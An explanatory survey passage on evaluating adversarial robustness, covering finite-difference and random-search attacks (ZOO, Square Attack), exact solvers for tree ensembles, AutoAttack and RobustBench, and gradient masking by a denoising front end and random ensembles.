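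Tramèr and colleagues did not test the argument that BPDA would fail. They left it as an exercise for the reader to find a smooth approximation of k-WTA that would let gradient descent succeed. Whether such an approximation exists doesn't affect the verdict on the defense, because finite differences don't require one.

The secml-torch tutorial attacks a k-WTA network on five images. Ordinary PGD from another library, Foolbox, left all five correctly classified. A version that returns the best image found during the run, instead of the last one, takes little extra computation and left three correctly classified. Averaged finite differences with 300 samples per step left one. Five images are too few to measure robust accuracy. Returning the best image probably helped because PGD on a jagged loss, like SPSA without early stopping, can step off an adversarial example it has already found.

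### Choosing the step size

As the earlier rounding example showed, a finite difference with too short a step can miss every jump. When the jumps are irregular, a longer step can also point the wrong way. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel, which starts at 109, by at most 8 in either direction. The margin, which the attacker wants to push below zero, depends on the pixel's value as follows:

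| Pixel value | below 104 | 104–108 | 108–112 | 112–116 | 116–120 | above 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10 | 7 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 14 |

The attacker can succeed by raising the pixel to 117. An attack that compares the margins at 109 + h and 109 − h gets a different answer for each step h:

| Step h | Margin at 109 + h | Margin at 109 − h | Estimated slope | Resulting move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
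| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.25 | down (wrong) |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | −0.58 | up (right) |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 0.1 | down (wrong) |

With a step of 0.5, both probes land on the same plateau. A step of 2 crosses one small jump, which goes in the wrong direction. A step of 6 reflects the general downward trend. With a step of 20, the probes land far outside the budget, where the values are irrelevant to the attack.

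A small step is also unreliable near a jump. If the pixel is at 112, a step of 0.1 gives a slope of (3 − 8) / 0.2 = −25, although the margin falls by only about 1 per unit between 109 and 117. A step of 0.01 gives −250. The jump's contribution to the estimate grows as the step shrinks, while the trend's contribution stays the same. In an image with thousands of values, each probe crosses many unrelated jumps, and with a small step they outweigh the trend. An attacker can average over more samples, but a wider step reduces the noise without extra queries.

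Sinay, Sarafian and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Gradient Learning for Black-Box Optimization*, saw the same effects in general optimisation problems. On a step function, gradient estimates averaged over a small radius spiked at the jumps and made the search erratic, while estimates over a larger radius were smooth enough for the search to descend across the steps. However, a larger radius makes the estimates less accurate. For functions with a continuous gradient, they prove that the error in the averaged gradient is at most proportional to the radius. Their method therefore starts with a large radius to find a low region, then shrinks it to settle within that region.

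For the k-WTA networks, a probe size of 8/255 is about 30 times the distance that Tramèr and colleagues plotted, so each estimate averages over many plateaus. It also matches the radius of the region the attack may search. An evaluator facing an unfamiliar model can try several sizes and keep the one that finds the most adversarial examples, since a bad choice can only weaken the attack.

### Tree ensembles and ZOO

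A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a web address is longer than 60 characters, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Boosted trees, which the XGBoost library trains, add up the numbers from many trees, while a random forest averages them. In both, the output stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, and then it jumps. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The output of a k-WTA network, by contrast, may slope slightly between jumps.

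Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost models and random forests that detect phishing addresses or malicious network traffic. They ran three gradient-free attacks: ZOO, which estimates the slope for one feature at a time; HopSkipJump, which uses only labels; and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. They scaled each feature by its standard deviation and gave the attacker a budget of up to 0.3 standard deviations of change per feature. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3, so a lower index means a stronger attack.

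| Dataset (features) | Model | Unaltered accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
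| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

ZOO hardly affected XGBoost on three of the four datasets. Rajhans and Khawarev report an index of 0.97 to 0.99 on all four, but their table gives 0.886 on UNSW-NB15. Square Attack was the strongest against every model. HopSkipJump came second except against the random forest on UNSW-NB15, where ZOO did slightly better. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on each dataset and varied little.

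Square Attack performed best with only 150 queries per input, while ZOO had 980 on the phishing data. HopSkipJump probably ran too briefly to do well, with only eight rounds of 20 random directions each. Rajhans and Khawarev also tested it on 120 inputs instead of 300.

They attribute ZOO's failure to the flat regions inside the trees' leaves. When both probes land in the same leaves, the estimated slope is zero, which gives the attack no direction to move in. To check whether more computation would help, they let ZOO estimate the slope for more features at a time and raised the number of steps from 20 to 200. Neither change affected the index for XGBoost on the phishing data, and they conclude that the failure is inherent in the model's piecewise-constant output.

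That conclusion goes too far, because they neither report nor vary the distance between ZOO's probes. This distance determines whether a probe crosses a threshold, and repeating a probe that is too short gives zero every time. On UNSW-NB15, where they believe some probes did cross thresholds, ZOO had some effect on XGBoost, and a larger effect when it covered more features. A wider probe might have helped on the other datasets too. The experiment shows that ZOO can't test an XGBoost model with these settings, but not that every finite-difference attack would fail.

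ZOO did better against random forests, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to the smoother output that comes from averaging many trees. They also suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features, because its index was only 0.679 on the dataset with ten features. The HIKARI-2021 results do not support this, since ZOO's index was 0.654 on that dataset, which has 83 features.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading the ZOO index can be. They retrained the phishing XGBoost model on data that included Square Attack examples. The index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, so the model became much harder to fool. The index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so an evaluator who relied on it would have thought retraining had made the model slightly worse.

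A low index does not show that a real intruder could evade these detectors, because the attacks change each feature separately and can produce combinations that are impossible in practice. For example, the number of bytes in a network connection limits how many packets it can contain, but the attacks do not enforce this limit.

### Label-only attacks and exact solvers

Label-only attacks can cross flat regions because they search for the decision boundary and do not need the scores to change. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) introduced one such method, the OPT attack, which also works on boosted trees. OPT can follow a slope because the distance to the boundary usually varies gradually with the search direction, even when the model's output changes in steps.

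An attacker can also calculate the smallest adversarial change to a tree ensemble's input exactly, which is rarely possible for large neural networks. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a variable for each threshold question and each leaf. Its constraints require the answers to be consistent (a feature can't be both below 3 and above 5), select one leaf in each tree, and make the total of the selected leaves give the wrong class. The solver finds the input closest to the original that meets these constraints.

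The result is the true minimum distance for that input, so the evaluator can calculate exact robust accuracy at any budget. Other attacks give only an upper bound. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the program has no solution, no adversarial example exists. Kantchelian and colleagues used the solver on a digit recognition task and found both boosted trees and random forests "extremely susceptible" to evasion.

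Finding the exact distance can be slow. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) needed about 0.01 seconds per input for a small medical dataset, 375 seconds for MNIST and 52 minutes for a particle physics dataset. They compared the exact distances with those from several attacks on boosted trees, including Sign-OPT, a faster version of OPT; Cube, a score-based attack that moves a few random features at a time to the limit of the budget; and LT-Attack, their own white-box method. The table gives the average ℓ∞ distance, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

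| Dataset | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| Forest cover type | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| MNIST | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

The label-only attacks came close on the breast cancer data but were far off on the image datasets. On MNIST, the average minimum perturbation was 0.014, or about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, while HopSkipJump needed 30 and Sign-OPT 50 on the same scale. An evaluator who tested this model at a budget of 0.05 with HopSkipJump alone could conclude that it was fairly robust. Zhang and colleagues calculated the slowest exact results from only 50 inputs instead of 500, but sampling differences are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

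The LT-Attack paper argues that label-only attacks get stuck because the decision boundary of a tree ensemble is rugged. Its flat faces meet at right angles, and moving along it from one corner to a better one often means first getting further from the original input. LT-Attack avoids this by representing an input as the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, and searching the lists that differ in a single leaf. Among those that still give the wrong class, it moves to the one closest to the original input, even if that is far from the current input in feature space. The attack took 0.24 seconds per MNIST image and found perturbations within about twice the minimum size. It requires full knowledge of the trees, which an evaluator normally has.

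The exact solver can also confirm that a defense works. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST trees from a robust training method, the average minimum adversarial perturbation rose from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. The average perturbation found by Sign-OPT rose from 0.195 to 0.513, a factor of less than three. Sign-OPT understated the improvement because it had greatly overestimated the original model's robustness.

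## Random search in a standard test suite: Square Attack and AutoAttack

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019), the random search that did best against the tree-based detectors, builds on a 1960s method that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. It does not estimate gradients or maintain a population of candidates. A few months after it appeared, it became the only gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the usual test for new image defenses.

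### The attack step by step

The attack needs the model's scores, from which it computes the margin. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, choose +ε or −ε at random in each of the three colour channels and add it to the original values.
2. Pick a square of the current size at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every value of that channel inside the square to its original value plus that number.
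4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 120 is always either 112 or 128 during the attack. Values less than 8 away from 0 or 255 are exceptions, because the full change could take them outside the pixel range.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The evaluator chooses p, the share of the image that the first squares cover. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. On a 224-pixel-wide ResNet-50 input, p = 0.05 gives squares 50 pixels wide at first, 35 after ten steps and 3 at the end. The attack is not very sensitive to p. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on an undefended ResNet-50, and the attack fooled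 the model on every image with every value, using fewer than 140 queries on average.

### Why the changes stay at the limit

If the loss is locally linear, the best perturbation uses the whole budget. For example, if the loss has slopes of 3 and −1 with respect to two values and ε is 8, moving the first down by 8 and the second up by 8 lowers the loss by 32, while moving each by 4 lowers it by only 16. Real losses are not linear, but Andriushchenko and colleagues observed, as RayS's designers did, that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have nearly every value at the limit. Trying only the two extremes for each value also leaves far fewer images to search.

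Using only the extremes of the budget also makes each comparison more informative. When a square changes sign, its values move by 2ε, the largest change the budget allows, so the effect on the score is large and even a staircase-shaped loss is likely to change. A later square can cover the same pixels and reverse an earlier choice. However, the attack cannot find an adversarial example that exists only in the interior of the budget.

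Square Attack uses squares because the first layer of an image classifier usually slides small filters over the image, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. Among shapes with the same number of pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. For a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14, and a strip 2 pixels wide covers none.

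Using one sign per channel helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. If all 2,500 values in a 50 by 50 block have the same slope, moving them together changes the loss by 2,500 units, whereas with random signs most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about 50. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the contribution of each choice on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale:

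| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Random search with independent signs provably converges if the loss is smooth and the size of the perturbation is unlimited. The proof does not cover the faster version, which uses one sign for the whole square. If the slopes of the loss were equal in size and alternated in sign like a checkerboard, changing a 2 by 2 square of pixels by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged to first order.

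### Queries on ImageNet

The main comparison used three undefended ImageNet networks, the same ε of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong class counted as a success. Bandits estimates gradients from changes to whole tiles of pixels. SignHunter, like RayS, flips the signs of smaller and smaller blocks, but it uses the scores. CMA-ES is the tiled version from Meunier, Atif and Teytaud. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed and its mean number of queries.

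| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| CMA-ES | 0.8%, 630 | 0.0%, 270 | 0.1%, 219 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the striped start alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

The average query counts cover only successful attacks, which makes an attack that fails on hard images look more efficient. In the ℓ2 version of the experiment on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all broke, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

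Square Attack also did well when it had to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. It succeeded on every image with a median of 2,859 queries, against 4,692 for CMA-ES. Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the cross-entropy for this task, because the margin compares the chosen class with whichever other class currently scores highest. They suspect that this other class keeps changing, and that successive squares then cancel each other's effects.

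### Logit pairing

Networks trained with logit pairing are a better test of how an attack handles masked gradients than undefended networks are. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a term to the training loss that pushes the logits of two images to be similar. The two images are an image and its adversarial version in adversarial logit pairing, and two unaltered images in clean logit pairing. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Clean pairing and logit squeezing take less computation because they need no adversarial examples during training, and Kannan and colleagues found clean pairing competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. With adversarial pairing, they reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, up from 1.5%.

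*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) refuted the ImageNet claim with a targeted attack that reduced the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing to 0.6%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then examined the methods that need less computation. These networks have nonzero gradients, but the loss surface around an image can have many local peaks. PGD climbs the nearest one and stops, so whether it finds an adversarial example depends on where it starts. With the default 40 small steps on MNIST, PGD left the logit-squeezing network with 70.6% accuracy. Using more and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and repeating the attack from 10,000 random starts reduced it to 5.0%.

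Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack once on the same networks, with up to 20,000 queries per image. The table combines their results with those of Mosbach and colleagues. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale for MNIST and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10. PGD with restarts used 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, default | PGD, restarts | SPSA | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
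|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 44.8% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, Square Attack came close to PGD with restarts on one network and beat it on the other, using a small fraction of the computation. At 200 steps per start, PGD could take two million gradient steps on one image, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. On CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts was slightly stronger, so the gradients contained useful information there.

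The other gradient-free attacks did much worse on MNIST. SPSA used at least 1.6 million evaluations per image and still left 54.1% accuracy on the squeezing network. An evaluator comparing it with default PGD would have noticed that something was wrong, but not that the network had almost no robustness. SPSA probably failed for the same reason as PGD. It follows a slope measured over a short distance, so it can also stop on the nearest peak. On MNIST, a new square in Square Attack can change the pixels it covers by 0.6 of the pixel range, enough to jump over many of the peaks.

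Adversarial pairing did better on small images. On MNIST, networks trained with it kept 85.7% to 89.9% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack that Mosbach and colleagues used, about the same as networks with ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains in some settings were real or due to the distorted loss.

### Two further cases of masking

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks has masked gradients under ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 radius of 2, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy and Square Attack left 16.7%. SignHunter left 95.9% because it spread the budget evenly over all 784 pixels, so each could change by only 0.07. Good ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places, so Square Attack's ℓ2 version repeatedly picks two windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget to strengthen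 the perturbation in the other.

The other case is a randomised defense that averages the model's output over points sampled on spheres around the image. At ε = 8, its accuracy under PGD was 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, but under Square Attack it was only 15.8% and 0.4%. Randomness does not always stop a gradient-free attack, although other randomised models have resisted Square Attack far better.

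### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because evaluators kept getting misleading results from badly chosen settings, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. The evaluator sets nothing. The four attacks run one after another, and each works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of its 100 iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
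2. **APGD with a logit ratio.** This attack divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 5 and 1, the ratio is 4/8, and multiplying all of them by 100 gives 400/800, so rescaling cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. **FAB.** The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of searching inside a fixed budget. It also uses gradients and aims at nine classes.
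4. **Square Attack.** It runs once, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack gives Square Attack a fairly tight limit of 5,000 queries. It still shrinks the squares on the schedule designed for 10,000, so the last two reductions never happen. On a CIFAR-10 image, with AutoAttack's p of 0.8, the squares end up 4 pixels wide instead of 2.

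### What Square Attack added

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy of the four attacks on nine models. Eight were MNIST networks, where it beat the best gradient attack by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and the ninth was a k-WTA network, where it led by 11.9 points. It tied at 0% on another MNIST network, and a gradient attack was strongest on the other 39 models. The table shows some typical and extreme cases.

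| Model | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| MNIST, Jang and co-authors | 94.61% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
| CIFAR-10, k-WTA | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
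| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

On the eight MNIST networks, the three gradient attacks together lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 points beyond Square Attack alone. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack usually added little to the gradient attacks. For 17 of the 25 models tested at ε = 8, accuracy under the full ensemble was less than a quarter of a point lower than under the best single gradient attack, so Square Attack contributed less than a quarter of a point.

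Square Attack's usefulness as a cross-check depends on the gradient attack it is paired with. It beat APGD with cross-entropy on 16 of the 49 models. On one CIFAR-10 network whose designers had replaced the usual training loss, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy and Square Attack left 35.82%. But APGD with the logit ratio left 0%, so the problem with the first result was the attack's loss function. Square Attack alone would have shown that 89.48% was wrong, but its own estimate was still far from the true figure.

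The limits of the check are clearer on the defenses that RayS had exposed as falsely robust. On adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and SENSE, Square Attack left between 59% and 67% accuracy, far more than RayS had. AutoAttack left 34% to 37%, less than RayS, mostly because of the targeted logit ratio. Gradients were therefore usable on these networks, and an attack with the right objective lowered accuracy further than either gradient-free method did. On SENSE, Square Attack was weaker even than APGD with cross-entropy, leaving 61.30% accuracy against 56.64%, so comparing only those two would have given no warning that robustness was overestimated.

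Only on the k-WTA network in the study did no gradient attack in the suite come close to Square Attack. FAB failed on every image, and the network's discontinuities hindered both versions of APGD. AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50% robust accuracy was still too high. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts and measured 8.0% on 500 images. The finite-difference attack of Tramèr and colleagues had left almost no robust accuracy on a k-WTA network, though not necessarily the same one. Including a gradient-free attack revealed that the defense was weak, but a single run with a fixed query limit could not measure how weak.

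Croce and Hein also made a version of AutoAttack for randomised defenses. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step (EOT), and Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the average over 20 queries. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random change restores the correct label. In all nine tests, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below what the defenses' designers had claimed. Square Attack contributed little. It left accuracy at 73% or higher in the seven tests where they report it, while APGD with cross-entropy left at most 49%. AutoAttack can still fail badly on random ensembles, and some newer defenses are designed specifically to mislead Square Attack.

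### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It covers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and ImageNet with a budget of 4. It does not cover MNIST, where Square Attack had been strongest.

RobustBench does not try to evaluate every kind of defense. It accepts only models that meet three conditions:

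- **Gradients that are generally not zero.** Rounding defenses such as thermometer encoding fail this condition. An evaluator could attack them with gradient-free methods, but Croce and colleagues consider these weaker than gradient attacks, and BPDA needs a new approximation for each defense.
- **No randomness when classifying.** EOT is not always sufficient, and a model that can label the same image differently on different runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy.
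- **No optimisation loop when classifying.** Computing gradients through the loop is very expensive or difficult, and evaluators usually have to design a separate attack for each such defense. A defense like PixelDefend would fail this condition.

A new entry also needs a public paper, and its submitters must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers list results without weights only temporarily and mark them as unverified. Croce and colleagues say they will relax the conditions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. They acknowledge that leaving these models out may bias the leaderboard, but prefer that to listing accuracies that could be far too high.

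The k-WTA network met all three conditions, and because of it AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. The leaderboard flags such entries as potentially unreliable, and the k-WTA network was the only one when Croce and colleagues published their paper. They ran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts, which lowered its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. They also accept results from attacks designed for specific models and list each entry's lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's.

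The warning makes the cross-check a rule that requires no judgment from the evaluator, but the warning cannot appear if all four attacks fail.

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack its current standard tool. Researchers with less computing power sometimes shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps Square Attack but drops FAB because it is ineffective on the paper's models. It also cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

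The excluded defenses still have no equivalent test suite. *Auto-ART* lists gradient masking as an open problem because no single procedure covers both deterministic and randomised models.

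## A front-end network that masks gradients, alone and in a random ensemble

AutoAttack relies on Square Attack to catch models whose gradients mislead its other three attacks. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such a model, and Square Attack was very effective against it. They then combined three of these models, choosing one at random for each query, and both Square Attack and a finite-difference attack failed against this ensemble. They wanted to document a weakness in automatic evaluation and did not claim that the model was robust.

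### A differentiable front end

Each model has two parts. The backbone is an ordinary image classifier with frozen weights. In front of it is DnCNN, a small network designed to remove noise from images. It consists of convolutions, which slide small filters over the image, along with batch normalisation, which rescales the results, and ReLU activations. A skip connection adds the original image back at the end, so the front end computes

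f(x) = x + r(x)

where r(x) is a correction to the image. The backbone then classifies f(x).

Every part of this model is differentiable, and an evaluator inspecting its design would find none of the three causes of unusable gradients. It has no rounding step, no jumps like those in a k-WTA network, no randomness and no long loop. Ordinary classifiers use the same components, including skip connections, which designers add to help gradients pass through many layers.

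Boytsov and colleagues trained the front end by adversarial training. They used PGD to build adversarial examples against the whole model, then adjusted only the front end's weights to make the backbone classify them correctly. The learning rate was tiny, around 0.000001, and training lasted at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 typically needs dozens. This worked every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and with several backbones.

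This kind of training can succeed by making the model harder to fool or by making PGD worse at fooling it. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a network can overfit to the attack used in training by masking its gradients. Small weight changes are unlikely to make a fragile classifier robust, but they could be enough to disturb its gradients.

### One model

Boytsov and colleagues ran the tests on 500 images from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 200 from ImageNet at ε = 4. PGD ran for 50 steps from five starting points. The finite-difference attack was a ten-step PGD that estimated the gradient by changing small groups of pixels together. For BPDA, they used the identity function as the stand-in for the front end, since f(x) is close to x. The table gives accuracy for two backbones, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. The first gradient column is ordinary PGD, and the second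 combines the APGD and FAB attacks from AutoAttack. Dashes mark attacks that they skipped because PGD had already succeeded.

| Model | Unaltered | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, backbone alone | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | 3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, backbone alone | 83% | 0% | – | 18% | 60% | – |
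| ImageNet, with front end | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 62% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks clearly exposed the gradient masking. PGD left 88% accuracy and AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 75%, but Square Attack left 1%. The two gradient-free attacks did about as well with the front end as without it, so the front end gave no protection. BPDA confirmed this by reducing accuracy to 0%.

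The ImageNet rows show that a weak gradient-free attack can miss gradient masking. Finite-difference PGD left 62% accuracy, more than the 48% left by APGD and FAB, so comparing the two results would have raised no suspicion. Finite-difference PGD also left 60% on the bare backbone, whose true robust accuracy was 0%. Square Attack left 21%, which was low enough to suggest a problem but still far too high as an estimate of robust accuracy.

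Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients for numerical faults and found none. Over 50 steps of PGD, no gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient values were below 0.01 in absolute value, with or without the front end. The main difference was that the front end produced more extreme values, by a factor of ten to a hundred.

A small correction can produce extreme gradients if it varies quickly. Suppose the front end computes f(x) = x + r(x) for a single pixel value x on a 0 to 1 scale, with the correction r(x) = 0.001 · sin(10,000x). The correction changes the pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. But the slope of r swings between −10 and 10, so the slope of f swings between −9 and 11 and is negative about 47% of the time. PGD would get the wrong direction on almost half of its steps, even though every derivative is exact.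 A finite difference with δ = 0.01 would give a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, because the correction can add at most 0.002 to a difference that is divided by 0.02. BPDA uses a slope of 1. The real front end is far more complicated and may work differently, but the extreme values in its gradients are consistent with this explanation.

Two other results suggest masking. Boytsov and colleagues increased the budget on CIFAR-10 until an attacker could replace the whole image, and the models with front ends still kept some accuracy under gradient attack. They also ran finite-difference PGD on 2,000 images against three networks with ordinary adversarial training and no front end. Accuracy was between 53% and 65% under this attack, compared with between 42% and 53% under PGD. Finite-difference PGD is therefore normally the weaker attack, so its success against the front end is stronger evidence of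 masking.

### Three models chosen at random

The ensemble contains three models with the same design and picks one at random for each prediction or gradient it returns. The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack column combines Square Attack with APGD, which averages 20 gradients per step (EOT).

| Ensemble | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
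|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without front ends | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | 66% | – |
| With front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

Square Attack left 74% accuracy on the random ensemble, compared with 1% on a single model. The finite-difference attack left 64%, compared with 5%. The ensemble was not robust, but it appeared fairly robust under every attack except BPDA.

The ensemble without front ends is the control. Square Attack did no better against it (76% accuracy), so the random choice of model was enough to defeat that attack. PGD reduced the same ensemble to 2% accuracy, so randomness did little to stop a gradient attack. Because the front ends stop PGD and the randomness stops the query attacks, both kinds of attack fail against the ensemble with front ends, but for different reasons.

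This control does not hold on ImageNet. Without front ends, Square Attack left 2% accuracy on both the ResNet-18 ensemble and a single ResNet-18, and the finite-difference attack left 23% on both. For the other backbones, the ensemble and single-model results were nearly the same. This may be because the three backbones in each ensemble were copies of one publicly available network, in which case choosing between them at random would change nothing. With separately trained front ends, Square Attack left 48% accuracy.

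PGD's success against the CIFAR-10 ensemble surprised Boytsov and colleagues, because PGD did not average its gradients and each step could use a different model. They found that the three models were similar enough for one adversarial example to fool all of them. To test this, they built ensembles from three different designs, each adversarially trained and without a front end. For models trained at ε = 2, PGD left 30% accuracy on average against the individual models and 64% against the random ensemble. AutoAttack, which averages gradients, left 29%. AutoAttack can therefore work against a random ensemble if its members' gradients are usable.

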